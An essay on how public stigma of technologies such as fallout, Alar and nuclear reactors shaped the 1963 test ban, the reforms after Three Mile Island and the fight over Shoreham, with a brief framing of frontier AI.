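# How public stigma of a technology shapes which safety measures become politically possible

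## What technological stigma is and how it reaches the law

Technological stigma is a lasting mark on a technology, product or place that makes people shun it as tainted, more than their estimate of the risk alone would explain. A safety measure is a law, rule, treaty, standard or facility meant to reduce harm from a technology. It is politically possible when decision-makers can adopt and keep it, given what voters, courts and interest groups will accept. Stigma can make one measure easy to adopt and another nearly impossible, and the easier one is not always the one that reduces harm most.

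The ancient Greeks used the word stigma for a mark on a person's body that signified disgrace. Social scientists later applied it to the treatment of outcast people and groups, and from the 1980s American risk researchers, many of them working with the psychologist Paul Slovic, extended it to things. Robin Gregory, James Flynn and Slovic published "Technological Stigma" in *American Scientist* in 1995. In *Coping with Stigma*, Kunreuther and Slovic (1999) explain the extension by the link with risk, since the Greeks branded people they thought dangerous to society and modern publics avoid certain technologies, places and products for a similar reason.

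### Taint, fear, interest and taboo

Danger alone does not make people stigmatize a product. Millions of people keep poisonous drain cleaner under the sink, but a trace of the same poison in a jar of baby food could ruin the brand. *The Affect Heuristic* (2001), a book chapter on stigma that arises from risk, argues that people shun a stigmatized thing partly because it was, or should have been, wholesome and now looks blemished.

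Stigma differs from high perceived risk in how people respond to new evidence. Someone who merely thinks a product is dangerous should worry less when the estimated danger falls, but if the product is stigmatized, a lower estimate may change little. At a landfill near Los Angeles, experts told residents that the odors were harmless, and a state survey found no statistical difference in deaths, cancer or liver disease between the area and comparison communities. Kunreuther and Slovic report that many residents were not reassured. Persistent fear is weak evidence of stigma, though, because people who distrust the experts will also discount the survey.

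Opposition based on interests has a different remedy, since a household that fights a project over its electricity bill, its land or a threatened job may well settle for money or a change of plan. In practice stigma and interests are hard to separate, because stigma creates interests of its own. A homeowner who believes a nearby landfill is harmless still loses money if buyers believe otherwise, which is why Kunreuther and Slovic recommend insurance and guaranteed property values for communities that host such sites.

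A moral taboo condemns an act whatever its consequences. Many people, for example, would object to cloning a human being even if doctors could do it safely. Stigma differs because it starts from a danger, real or supposed. Taboo and stigma are hard to tell apart when people call a technology unnatural, because the word can express either a fear or a prohibition.

A stigma can be justified, because it is measured against a person's own estimate of the risk, and that estimate may be right. Kunreuther and Slovic say that a restaurant with filthy kitchens deserves its reputation, and that losing customers works as a punishment and a deterrent. The response to British beef was harder to judge. After press reports in 1995 that eating it might cause a fatal brain disease, consumption in Britain fell 20% by Christmas and about 1.4 million households stopped buying it. Farmers and officials eventually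 destroyed hundreds of thousands of cattle. Writing in 1999, Kunreuther and Slovic thought the science inconclusive and left open whether the response was a public health miracle or a wild exaggeration. Scientists have since established that infected cattle did pass the disease to people, so those households had good reason to stop buying beef. The disease has killed nearly 180 people in Britain.

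### How a stigma forms

Some hazards are easier to stigmatize than others. In surveys that Slovic summarized in *Science* in 1987, people rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new, how controllable and how deadly they seemed, and two factors accounted for most of the variation. The first, dread, is the sense that a hazard is uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and unfairly distributed. The second, unfamiliarity, covers harms that are invisible, new, delayed or poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scored high on both. Experts' ratings of risk followed the expected number of deaths per year much more closely than the public's did. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the more people wanted it strictly regulated.

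Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that people judge both how risky and how useful something is from an overall feeling of liking or dislike, a shortcut they called the affect heuristic. It would explain the old puzzle of why people see less benefit in activities they consider riskier. Among real activities, risk and benefit should if anything rise together, because governments tend to prohibit things that are both dangerous and useless.

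Finucane and colleagues tested whether feeling links people's judgments of risk and benefit by having 54 Australian students rate 23 items, from bicycles to nuclear power plants, on both. About half had roughly five seconds per item. People in a hurry have less chance to weigh pros and cons, so a link based on feeling should be stronger among them. The correlation between rated risk and rated benefit, calculated for each item, averaged −0.37 among the hurried students and −0.12 among the rest.

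In a second experiment, a little over 200 students in Oregon read short paragraphs about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology. A paragraph on the good safety record of nuclear power lowered its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. It also raised the benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although it didn't mention benefits. But when a paragraph shifted the judgment it addressed, the other judgment moved in the predicted direction only 45% of the time. It didn't change 31% of the time and moved in the opposite direction in the remaining cases.

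Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. They again found an inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit, except that telling people a technology had few benefits did not make them think it riskier. They also point out that neither their study nor the original shows that feelings cause the link, since people could reach the same judgments by reasoning. For politics, the link matters more than its cause, because a message only about danger can also make a technology look less useful, and few people defend a technology that looks useless.

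An accident can stigmatize a technology even if it causes very few casualties. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) uses the term "signal value" for what people think an event implies about the future. A train wreck that kills many may cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because everyone understands trains. A small accident in a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can alarm a whole country if people conclude that nobody understands or controls the system and that worse will follow. Official conduct has signal value too. When a regulator resigns for reasons of conscience, people may infer that managers are hiding something. Even reassurance that a water contaminant poses a very low risk compared with other risks can give the impression that managers do not care who gets hurt.

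Such signals spread through society by a process called social amplification. Scientists, agencies, reporters, activists and friends each receive information about a risk, pass on part of it and add their own interpretation. Heavy coverage, open disputes among experts, dramatic reports and loaded images such as the mushroom cloud all raise alarm. Kasperson and colleagues cite the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them.

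The effects then spread through spillover, in which a bad judgment of one instance or use of a technology extends to others. When Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French cheesemakers at first celebrated, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, from all producers, then fell by more than 25%. Experimenters have since looked for spillover in attitudes to artificial intelligence. The process can also run in reverse, so that the public takes a serious hazard too lightly. Kasperson and colleagues list radon in homes, smoking and driving without seat belts as examples.

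Their framework, which they called "fledgling," explains episodes better than it predicts them. They did not claim that it could predict which risks would cause widespread alarm or how long a stigma would last. Metz, a more skeptical researcher, criticized the surveys of the images people attached to Nevada and nuclear waste, among other things, and argued that the fears people voice about nuclear sites do not show up in where they live or do business. Slovic, Flynn and Gregory (1994) replied in *Stigma Happens* that people are often not free to move, and that nobody had done the careful studies needed to show that there was no economic harm.

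They also had clear cases of avoidance. After radioactive cesium contaminated children in Goiânia, Brazil, hotels elsewhere in the country turned away the city's residents and people stoned cars from the region. Their other evidence is less clear. In 1982 someone poisoned capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, killing seven people, and the damage to the brand cost Johnson & Johnson more than $1 billion. But Tylenol won back most of its market within about a year, in new tamper-resistant packaging that federal rules soon required for similar drugs. A scare of that size need not cause lasting stigma, and the resulting rule addressed the way the poison had actually got into the capsules.

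In the spring of 1989, the CBS program *60 Minutes* reported that Alar, a chemical apple growers used to regulate the growth of their fruit, could cause cancer. The residue was invisible, the disease was delayed and dreaded, and parents thought of apples as the healthy choice. Millions of consumers stopped buying apples and apple products. Wholesale prices fell by about a third, and growers lost more than $100 million, roughly a tenth of their revenue, according to Slovic and colleagues. Kunreuther and Slovic regard the reaction as extreme, because the animal studies behind the report used doses large enough to be acutely toxic and no study of human populations had linked Alar to cancer. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took the chemical more seriously and classed its breakdown product as a probable human carcinogen. Growers stopped using Alar soon after the broadcast.

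### From feeling to law

Growers in Washington State then sued CBS, but a federal judge dismissed the case because the constitutional protection of free speech covers reporting of this kind. Legislatures in Florida, Washington and other states considered bills to let farmers recover damages from anyone who spreads false claims about farm chemicals without reliable scientific data, and some states passed them. These laws did not address cancer risk, and Kunreuther and Slovic doubted that such laws would ever succeed against the news media.

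Two concepts are central to the work of the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones. A venue is a body that can make or block a decision, such as a town council, court, regulator, legislature or supermarket chain. A policy image is the public's shared picture of a technology, made of facts and feelings, to which officials respond. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones 1991), the proposal for a book that became a standard work on American policymaking, traced eight issues through the twentieth century using magazine and newspaper coverage, congressional records and regulatory data. In 1955 Americans expected nuclear electricity to be "too cheap to meter." Twenty years later they thought nuclear power was dangerous and somehow devious. The image of pesticides worsened in the same way. Pesticides at first promised to wipe out malaria and the fire ant, but people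 later associated them with cancer and toxic waste.

In this account, every issue has rival images, but public attention tends to settle on one at a time. While that image is favorable, an industry and the officials who share its interests can run policy among themselves for decades, making only small adjustments. Opponents break this arrangement when the image turns negative and they find another venue, and policy then changes rapidly. Different venues can accept different images of the same issue at once, so a cause that is hopeless before a regulator friendly to the industry may do well before a judge or a state legislature.

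The choice of venue also shapes the measure, because each body has different powers. A town council can refuse a building permit, but it cannot write design standards for a reactor. A court can award damages or stop a project until an agency redoes its paperwork. A supermarket chain can remove a product from its shelves overnight, but it has no say over how a foreign laboratory tests it. Opponents of a stigmatized technology go to whichever venue will hear them and can get only what that venue has the power to grant, so whether the resulting measure reduces the danger is partly a matter of luck.

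Even a wholly negative public image does not determine which policy is adopted. Baumgartner and Jones note that drug abuse and child abuse have no politically legitimate defenders, yet policies toward them range from education to criminal punishment. Stigma deprives a technology of respectable advocates, which makes it easier to pass some measure. The choice of measure depends on which groups are organized and which proposals the venue they have found can adopt.

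Public stigma can also influence unelected regulators. Kasperson and colleagues describe how the EPA handled ethylene dibromide, a fumigant for soil and grain, in 1984. The public was mainly worried about chemicals in food and groundwater, so the agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that emissions from leaded gasoline were also a significant source. As a result, journalists, politicians and the public heard about cancer risks from contaminated food and water but not from air.

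Baumgartner and Jones's evidence is limited because it comes from one country with an unusually large number of venues and consists mostly of trends over time. Such trends can show that image and policy shifted together, but they are less good at showing which caused the other, or whether a third factor, such as rising costs, caused both.

### Frontier AI, benign uses and four questions

Stigma is unusually hard to direct at the right target in artificial intelligence, because one name covers very different things. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the training runs that produce them. The gravest fears are that people will use these systems for mass harm or that nobody will be able to control them. A benign use is one whose expected harm is small on the available evidence, such as transcribing a meeting. People often disagree about whether a use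 is benign, as when a student asks a chatbot for help with an essay. A bad feeling about AI in general can attach to both frontier AI and benign uses, but the venues that could act on each are mostly different.

Four questions allow a comparison between technologies as different as atomic bombs, tomatoes and chatbots.

1. **What did the public mark?** The mark can fall on something wider or narrower than the source of the danger. In 1989 it fell on apples, when the suspect was one chemical that growers could do without.
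2. **Which measure became possible, and in which venue?** This includes measures that passed in one place and failed in another, and those that became impossible everywhere.
3. **What did the measure do to the danger?** Kasperson and colleagues reject the idea of a "true" risk that exists apart from how society responds to it. The question needs only something narrower, such as radiation doses, accidents or deaths, and even these can be hard to establish. Measures can also backfire. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators around the world shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although shutting down and starting up are by far the riskiest stages of operation.
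4. **What did it do to low-risk uses?** Shoppers in 1989 had no way to tell treated apples from untreated ones, so growers who had never touched Alar lost sales too.

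## Nuclear fallout and the test ban of 1963

Between 1945 and 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 400 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The explosions produced radioactive particles, called fallout, that rain and snow brought back to the ground, often far from the test site. Most Americans paid little attention until 1954, when the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb over the Pacific in the Castle Bravo test. The explosion was as powerful as 1,000 Hiroshima bombs, nearly twice what the testers had expected (National Security Archive, 2003). Fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and contributed to the death of one man.

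### Strontium in milk and teeth

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that made American nuclear weapons, denied that testing harmed anyone's health. Its internal studies were less reassuring, particularly about strontium-90, a product of the explosions that loses half its radioactivity in 28 years. Cows ate strontium-90 with contaminated grass and passed it into their milk. Because the body treats strontium much like calcium, children who drank the milk built it into their bones and teeth. *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet from the Committee for Nuclear Information, a citizens' group in St. Louis, attributed about half of the strontium-90 in people's diet to milk. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, called strontium-90 "the most dreadful poison in the world." Parents could not see it or easily avoid it, and it might cause cancer years later. Slovic's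 surveys later linked these qualities to dread and unfamiliarity.

Scientists and other St. Louis residents founded the committee in April 1958 and began collecting baby teeth that December. The crown of a tooth keeps the strontium it took up while forming, so a tooth lost at six or seven records what the child, and to some extent the mother, ate years earlier. Volunteers left forms at schools, churches and dental clinics, and children who gave a tooth received a button reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science." Louise Reiss, the physician who ran the survey, reported on the first 20,439 teeth in *Science* in 1961. Her paper, *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth*, showed that teeth accurately recorded the strontium in children's bones. By 1970 the survey had collected more than 300,000 teeth.

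Opposition to testing spread well beyond St. Louis. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (2005) traces a movement of scientists, students, church groups and housewives across North America, Western Europe and Japan, and finds that fear of fallout drew the largest protests. Campaigners bought newspaper advertisements, circulated petitions and sailed boats into testing zones. Albert Schweitzer, a physician famous for his humanitarian work, made radio appeals against the tests.

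The baby tooth survey probably mattered more in the Senate than in President Kennedy's decision to sign the treaty. Louise Reiss's husband Eric, also a physician, testified to the Senate about the results. Some accounts credit the survey with the treaty itself, and according to The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014), it "ultimately persuaded" Kennedy to sign. But he had already proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in September 1961, before he telephoned Louise Reiss in the spring of 1962, a call her son recalls in the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity*. Kennedy also could not have seen the survey's best-known finding, that children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950, because the children born in 1963 had not yet lost any teeth when he signed.

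### What the treaty banned

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on August 5, 1963. The U.S. Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, and it took effect on October 10. Article I, reproduced in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, prohibits nuclear weapon tests and "any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. An explosion anywhere else, in practice underground, is illegal only if it spreads radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country responsible. The treaty does not limit the number or power of underground tests, or the weapons a country may build. It provides for no inspections, and a country may withdraw on three months' notice.

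Whether the treaty allows a test therefore depends on the fallout. It forbids a small explosion in the open air but allows a much larger one underground if the ground contains the fallout.

### Fallout fell and testing continued

Harold Rosenthal's *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children* tracked strontium-90 in St. Louis milk as well as in teeth. The level in milk was negligible before 1950. It averaged 20 picocuries (a very small unit of radioactivity) per gram of calcium in the first half of 1964, because debris from the heavy testing of 1961 and 1962 took time to come down. It had dropped to about 9 by 1967 and hardly changed after that. Rosenthal concluded that new strontium was still arriving. France and China, which had refused to sign the treaty, were still testing in the air.

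The tests also produced radioactive carbon. In a series from the US National Institute of Justice, the amount in the northern atmosphere rose from 0.98 times the 1950 reference level in 1940 to 1.83 times in 1963, then fell to 1.07 times by 2003. The long decline is a poor measure of the treaty's effect, because the oceans and plants absorb radioactive carbon and fossil fuel emissions dilute it. The magazine Eos reports that in 2021, partly because of those emissions, the level fell below its level before the first bombs.

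Comparing the treaty with an earlier, informal halt gives better evidence. The three countries stopped testing in late 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, the United States followed, and the two carried out more than 200 tests by the end of 1962. None of the three tested in the atmosphere after signing the treaty.

The test ban almost certainly saved lives. A federal study completed in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States, according to the National Security Archive. *Incisors in the heartland* (Mangano, 2011) reports that people from the St. Louis survey who died of cancer by age 50 had more than twice as much strontium-90 in their baby teeth as healthy donors. Mangano, who heads the group that now owns the leftover teeth, calls these results inconclusive. Still, the parents' fear was reasonable,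 and the ban addressed its cause.

The treaty did much less to slow the arms race. About two-thirds of all American and Soviet tests came after it, according to the yearly counts in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

| Nuclear tests | Through 1963 | From 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 347 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 221 | 494 |

The United States averaged about 24 nuclear tests a year from 1951 to 1958 and about 45 a year from 1964 to 1970. Most tests were meant to develop weapons or study their effects. Alvarez and Mangano (2022), who praise the treaty as a global environmental agreement, concede that it "did not slow the pace of nuclear buildup." It did make testing somewhat more expensive by moving it underground. The largest American underground test, described in the National Security Archive's *The Test Ban Challenge*, took place in Alaska in 1971 and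 had a yield of a little under five megatons, a third of Castle Bravo's.

Underground tests sometimes leaked. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) recounts that radioactive gas and particles from both superpowers' tests crossed international borders after 1963, and that American officials regarded some Soviet leaks as technical violations. Under a "gentlemen's agreement," neither government criticized the other in public.

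*Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) argues that the treaty also weakened the campaign for further limits by ending the most visible and offensive part of the arms race. The movement did fade in the 1960s, but Tannenwald gives another reason, that activists turned to the Vietnam War. The treaty and the turn to Vietnam came within a few years of each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

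### Why underground tests stayed legal

These results might suggest that governments removed the harm people felt in order to go on building weapons. The negotiators also had a technical reason for exempting underground tests. Distant monitors can detect an atmospheric test, partly by sampling the air for debris. An underground test registers as a tremor that can look like a small earthquake, so the United States insisted on visiting the sites of suspicious tremors. Soviet leaders considered such visits espionage, and Khrushchev later admitted in his memoirs that he had also wanted to keep inspectors from discovering how weak his country was.

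The two sides narrowed their disagreement over inspections. American officials first wanted 20 a year and later 8 to 10, and Kennedy was willing to consider 5 or 6. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered 2 or 3. He then withdrew the offer, and on July 2, 1963, he proposed a ban that would exempt underground tests and so avoid the inspection issue. Negotiators in Moscow finished the text in ten days that month.

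Part of the disagreement came from a mistake. After underground tests in 1958, the US Air Force told the negotiators that explosions were much harder to distinguish from earthquakes than experts had believed, which seemed to require more inspections. But the Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, and the work was so secret that the error went unnoticed for years.

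Better detection would not have removed American military leaders' objections to a full ban. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in April 1963 that the country could stay ahead only by testing vigorously "in all environments." Their opposition would have defeated any treaty in the Senate. Kimball and Boese report that Kennedy won their support by promising an aggressive program of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. As early as January 1959, John McCone, the chairman of the AEC, whose agency made the weapons, had proposed banning only atmospheric tests because he worried about the American position in nuclear weapons. Secretary of State Dulles rejected the plan because the Soviets could have used it to blame the United States for wrecking the talks.

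Later events also suggest that verification was only part of the obstacle to banning all tests. In 1996, governments agreed on a treaty that would do so, but U.S. Senate Republicans blocked it, with opponents still arguing that nobody could verify it. By 2003, monitors could detect tests above one kiloton, less than a tenth the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, with high probability, but the treaty has still not taken effect.

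Public fear of fallout had been widespread for years before 1963, so it does not explain why agreement came then. Moscow had rejected Western offers of an atmospheric ban in 1959 and 1961. In October 1962 the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the superpowers close to nuclear war. In *Kennedy, Khrushchev, and the test ban*, Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the AEC under Kennedy, traces the leaders' trust in each other to the peaceful end of that crisis. Kennedy also hoped a treaty would hinder China's nuclear program, and Khrushchev, who was quarreling with Beijing, could use one to isolate China.

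Fear of fallout kept a test ban on the agenda until a treaty could be negotiated. In 1958 Dulles told advisers that the United States could become morally isolated and lose allies such as Japan, Germany and Britain if it refused any limit on weapons. Public support for the finished treaty also helped Kennedy in the Senate. But the treaty exempted underground tests mostly because of the dispute over inspections and the military's conditions.

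### The stigma on the weapon itself

Fallout was a by-product of testing, whereas Tannenwald studies a stigma attached to the nuclear weapon itself, which discourages governments from using it in war. She calls it the nuclear taboo, a widespread belief that no country may use nuclear weapons first, even though the law still lets some countries own them. She uses "taboo" to mean a prohibition on something people consider dangerous.

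Nothing about nuclear weapons made a taboo on their use inevitable. Shortly after the Second World War, about 86% of Americans surveyed approved of the atomic bombings of Japan. In the 1950s the Eisenhower administration tried to persuade the world that small nuclear weapons were ordinary weapons. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the National Security Council in 1953, "Somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo." By 1957 he conceded that world opinion was not ready to accept the use of nuclear weapons in local wars.

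Tannenwald credits the anti-nuclear movement, the United Nations and countries without the bomb with most of this change. Campaigns about fallout contributed by changing the bomb's policy image from a very large explosive to something closer to poison gas. She thinks the 1963 treaty also helped, since governments had never before banned the testing of a weapon. If she is right, the test counts understate how much the treaty reduced the danger of nuclear war, because it made nuclear weapons harder to treat as normal even though it let countries keep designing them.

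The taboo also affected uses that their supporters considered low-risk. The AEC wanted to use nuclear explosions in industry, but the United States gave up the program in 1974. Officials had doubts about its feasibility and environmental effects. The economist Thomas Schelling thought the decisive argument against it was that such explosions would get the world used to nuclear blasts and weaken the inhibition against using the bomb. The taboo did not cover civilian reactors, which later acquired their own stigma.

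Critics reply that deterrence, the fear of nuclear retaliation, is enough to explain why no country has used the bomb since 1945. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues more broadly that leaders' practical interests, including their worry about setting a precedent, explain what he prefers to call a "tradition of nonuse." Such a tradition could end quickly if those interests changed.

Tannenwald answers that the taboo began to form before the superpowers reached a nuclear stalemate in the 1960s, and that leaders held back even against opponents without nuclear weapons. The United States did not use them in Korea or Vietnam, nor did the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. But these cases are not clear evidence of a taboo, because each opponent had a nuclear-armed supporter or gained one during the war, and leaders had reason to fear a wider conflict.

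Her strongest evidence is that leaders described the restraint in moral terms and complained about it. Dean Rusk, secretary of state under Kennedy and Johnson, wrote that using the bomb would have left the country with "the mark of Cain for generations." Eisenhower and Dulles did not share the taboo but gave way to it because other people held it. A leader who fears other people's moral outrage is also acting out of self-interest, so the record of their decisions is not enough to fully separate her explanation from Sagan's.

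## Reactor accidents and the rules that followed in the United States and Germany

Into the 1970s most Americans wanted the country to build more civilian nuclear reactors. A reactor makes electricity from the heat of splitting uranium. Its fuel stays hot after shutdown, and if the cooling fails the fuel can melt and release radioactive material, but a reactor cannot explode like a nuclear bomb. Many people confused the two dangers. In a 1979 *New York Times* poll, 36% of respondents thought a reactor accident could produce a mushroom cloud.

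### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, pumps failed in the non-nuclear part of a reactor at Three Mile Island, near Middletown, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure. The valve stuck open, but the control panel showed it as closed, so the operators did not know that cooling water was escaping as steam. They thought the system was overfilling and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

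The building around the reactor at Three Mile Island contained most of the radioactive material. About two million people nearby received an average dose of 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) cited a projection of 0.7 extra cancer deaths in a population where about 325,000 people would eventually die of cancer anyway. It concluded that the accident's main health effect was severe but short-lived mental stress.

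Officials caused some of that stress. On the third day, NRC staff misinterpreted a burst of radiation and recommended an evacuation, and the governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. Over the weekend other NRC officials wrongly feared that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor was about to explode.

Before the Three Mile Island accident, about 60% of Americans favored building more reactors and about 30% opposed it. In the Harris poll, supporters' lead fell from 26 points to 1 within weeks, then recovered to 12 by January 1980, according to Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a review of more than forty polls. Yet just after the accident, 30% of people called nuclear plants "not so safe", only two points more than six months earlier. Stigma could explain why support fell so much when perceived safety hardly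 changed, although people may also have stopped trusting the companies that ran the plants.

In October 1978, before the accident, a 56% majority opposed having a nuclear plant in their own community, and the accident barely changed that figure.

Researchers disagree about when American opinion hardened against nuclear power, and the sociologist Eugene Rosa has given two accounts. In *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, he wrote that Americans stayed ambivalent until 1986, when the explosion of the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl turned a large majority against new plants. But IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* reports that he found little effect from Chernobyl and linked much of the change to the buildup of nuclear weapons in Europe in the early 1980s. If the second account is right, part of the stigma of nuclear power came from nuclear weapons. Chernobyl did have at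 least a brief effect, since support for new plants fell to 19% in May 1986, according to Langer Research (2011).

### Training, inspection and emergency plans

President Carter asked John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to lead the inquiry. The Kemeny Commission found that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor and that the basic problems were with people and organizations. Regulators had studied the break of a huge pipe and neglected small failures, which are more likely and leave time for operators to make mistakes. More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at the company that supplied the reactor had warned that operators might turn off the emergency cooling, but nobody sent the operators new instructions.

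The commission also warned that regulations could become so complex that companies would mistake compliance for safety. It took no position on whether the country should build more reactors. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, a critic of nuclear power, wrote that the industry was relieved the report did not call for a moratorium on licensing.

Four main reforms followed, and they differed in how directly they addressed the causes.

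President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident wanted a single administrator to replace the five commissioners who ran the NRC. Carter kept the five-member structure but gave the chairman more power. The NRC also put at least two resident inspectors at every plant. In *TMI Lessons*, Jack Devanney, who supports nuclear power, argues that reorganizing the agency left its incentives unchanged. The NRC says its reforms significantly improved safety, but it is judging its own work. In 2002, after the NRC had let the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone an inspection, workers there found that acid had eaten a hole nearly through the reactor's steel lid.

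The changes to operator training came closest to addressing the cause of the accident. The NRC required better training and staffing, and plants improved their instruments and controls.

The commission found almost no detailed emergency plans in the communities around Three Mile Island. The official protection zone extended two miles from the plant, while the NRC had been considering evacuation out to twenty. From 1980, the NRC required workable plans for everyone within about ten miles before it would let a new reactor run. Such plans can reduce the harm from an accident but not its likelihood.

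Nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group. INPO sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each site and grades it privately. The industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. Each company had a reason to accept this, because an accident at any plant would damage them all. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. Here fear of stigma reduced the danger by giving competitors a reason to police one another.

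Reactors ran more reliably afterwards. The typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. This doesn't show which reform caused the improvement, since the companies were also gaining experience and had a financial interest in avoiding shutdowns.

### How an evacuation rule stopped Shoreham

The Long Island Lighting Company began building the Shoreham reactor, about 60 miles east of Manhattan, in 1973. In June 1979 some 15,000 people protested at the site. Federal law reserves authority over reactor safety for the NRC, but the new emergency rule gave local officials leverage because an evacuation plan ordinarily depended on county police, school buses and state agencies.

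In February 1983, with the Shoreham plant nearly finished, the Suffolk County legislature voted 15 to 1 that no emergency plan could protect residents and refused to take part in one. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. The company wrote its own plan, in which its employees would direct traffic, but a state court ruled that a private company could not exercise police powers. In 1987 the NRC changed its rule to assume that officials who refused to plan would still help in a real emergency, and in April 1989 it licensed the plant to run at full power.

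By then the company had agreed to sell the Shoreham plant to the state for one dollar in exchange for higher electricity rates. The plant never ran above 5% of its capacity in tests. Customers paid most of its nearly $6 billion cost, and Long Island went on burning oil and gas.

The county's objection had some substance. Long Island is narrow, the roads off it lead toward New York City, and people living east of the plant would have had to drive past it to leave. Many people near Three Mile Island had also left without being advised to, so an orderly evacuation of only the ten miles around the plant was doubtful. But the officials used a rule meant to limit the harm from an accident to keep the plant from running at all, rather than asking for a better plan.

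Massachusetts tried the same tactic against the Seabrook reactor, just across its border in New Hampshire, and failed. New Hampshire's governor supported the plant, and the NRC licensed it in 1990. New York succeeded because it could also offer the company higher rates in return for closing its plant.

### Stigma and the cost of building

Orders for new reactors in the United States collapsed before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which is often blamed for ending the country's reactor construction. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and two in 1978. Growth in electricity demand had slowed after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates made plants that took a decade to build very expensive. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40% of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

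Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue that the Three Mile Island accident itself halted the growth of the fleet, and estimate that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths. They start from an official goal of 1,000 plants by 2000, which was already out of reach by 1979. The accident probably hurt plants under construction the most, because changes to the rules could force their owners to redo finished work. The Kemeny Commission counted 92 plants with construction permits.

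Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, collected data on the "overnight" cost, meaning the construction cost without interest, of 349 reactors in seven countries. Among American reactors begun from 1967 to 1972 and finished before the Three Mile Island accident, the cost per unit of capacity nearly tripled. It rose further among those completed afterwards. Costs rose much less in several other countries and fell in South Korea, so expensive reactors are not inevitable. Koomey and other critics replied that overnight cost leaves out the interest that builds up during delays, a large part of a slow project's cost.

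In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that more than half of the increase in American nuclear construction costs from 1976 to 1987 came from "soft" items outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and they attributed only part of that to safety rules. At recent plants, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

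AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) gives regulation a larger role. It reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much and took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s, and attributes this to stricter NRC rules, particularly changes made during construction. It is hard to decide between these accounts because safety rules also add to soft costs. For example, the time a welder spends waiting for an inspector counts as unproductive, whether or not the inspection was necessary.

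Stigma probably did more to prevent a revival of nuclear power than to cause its decline. It encouraged stricter rules and made new sites hard to find, but American utilities would have stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s even without it.

### Germany's exit

Three Mile Island had very little effect on opinion in West Germany, according to Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World*. Germans had been protesting against planned reactors since the early 1970s, and their movement helped create the Green Party. In 1986, fallout from Chernobyl reached much of the country. A government of Social Democrats and Greens, elected in 1998, banned new reactors and negotiated an end to nuclear power by about 2022. Angela Merkel's center-right government later extended the reactors' lives into the 2030s, but that decision lasted only months.

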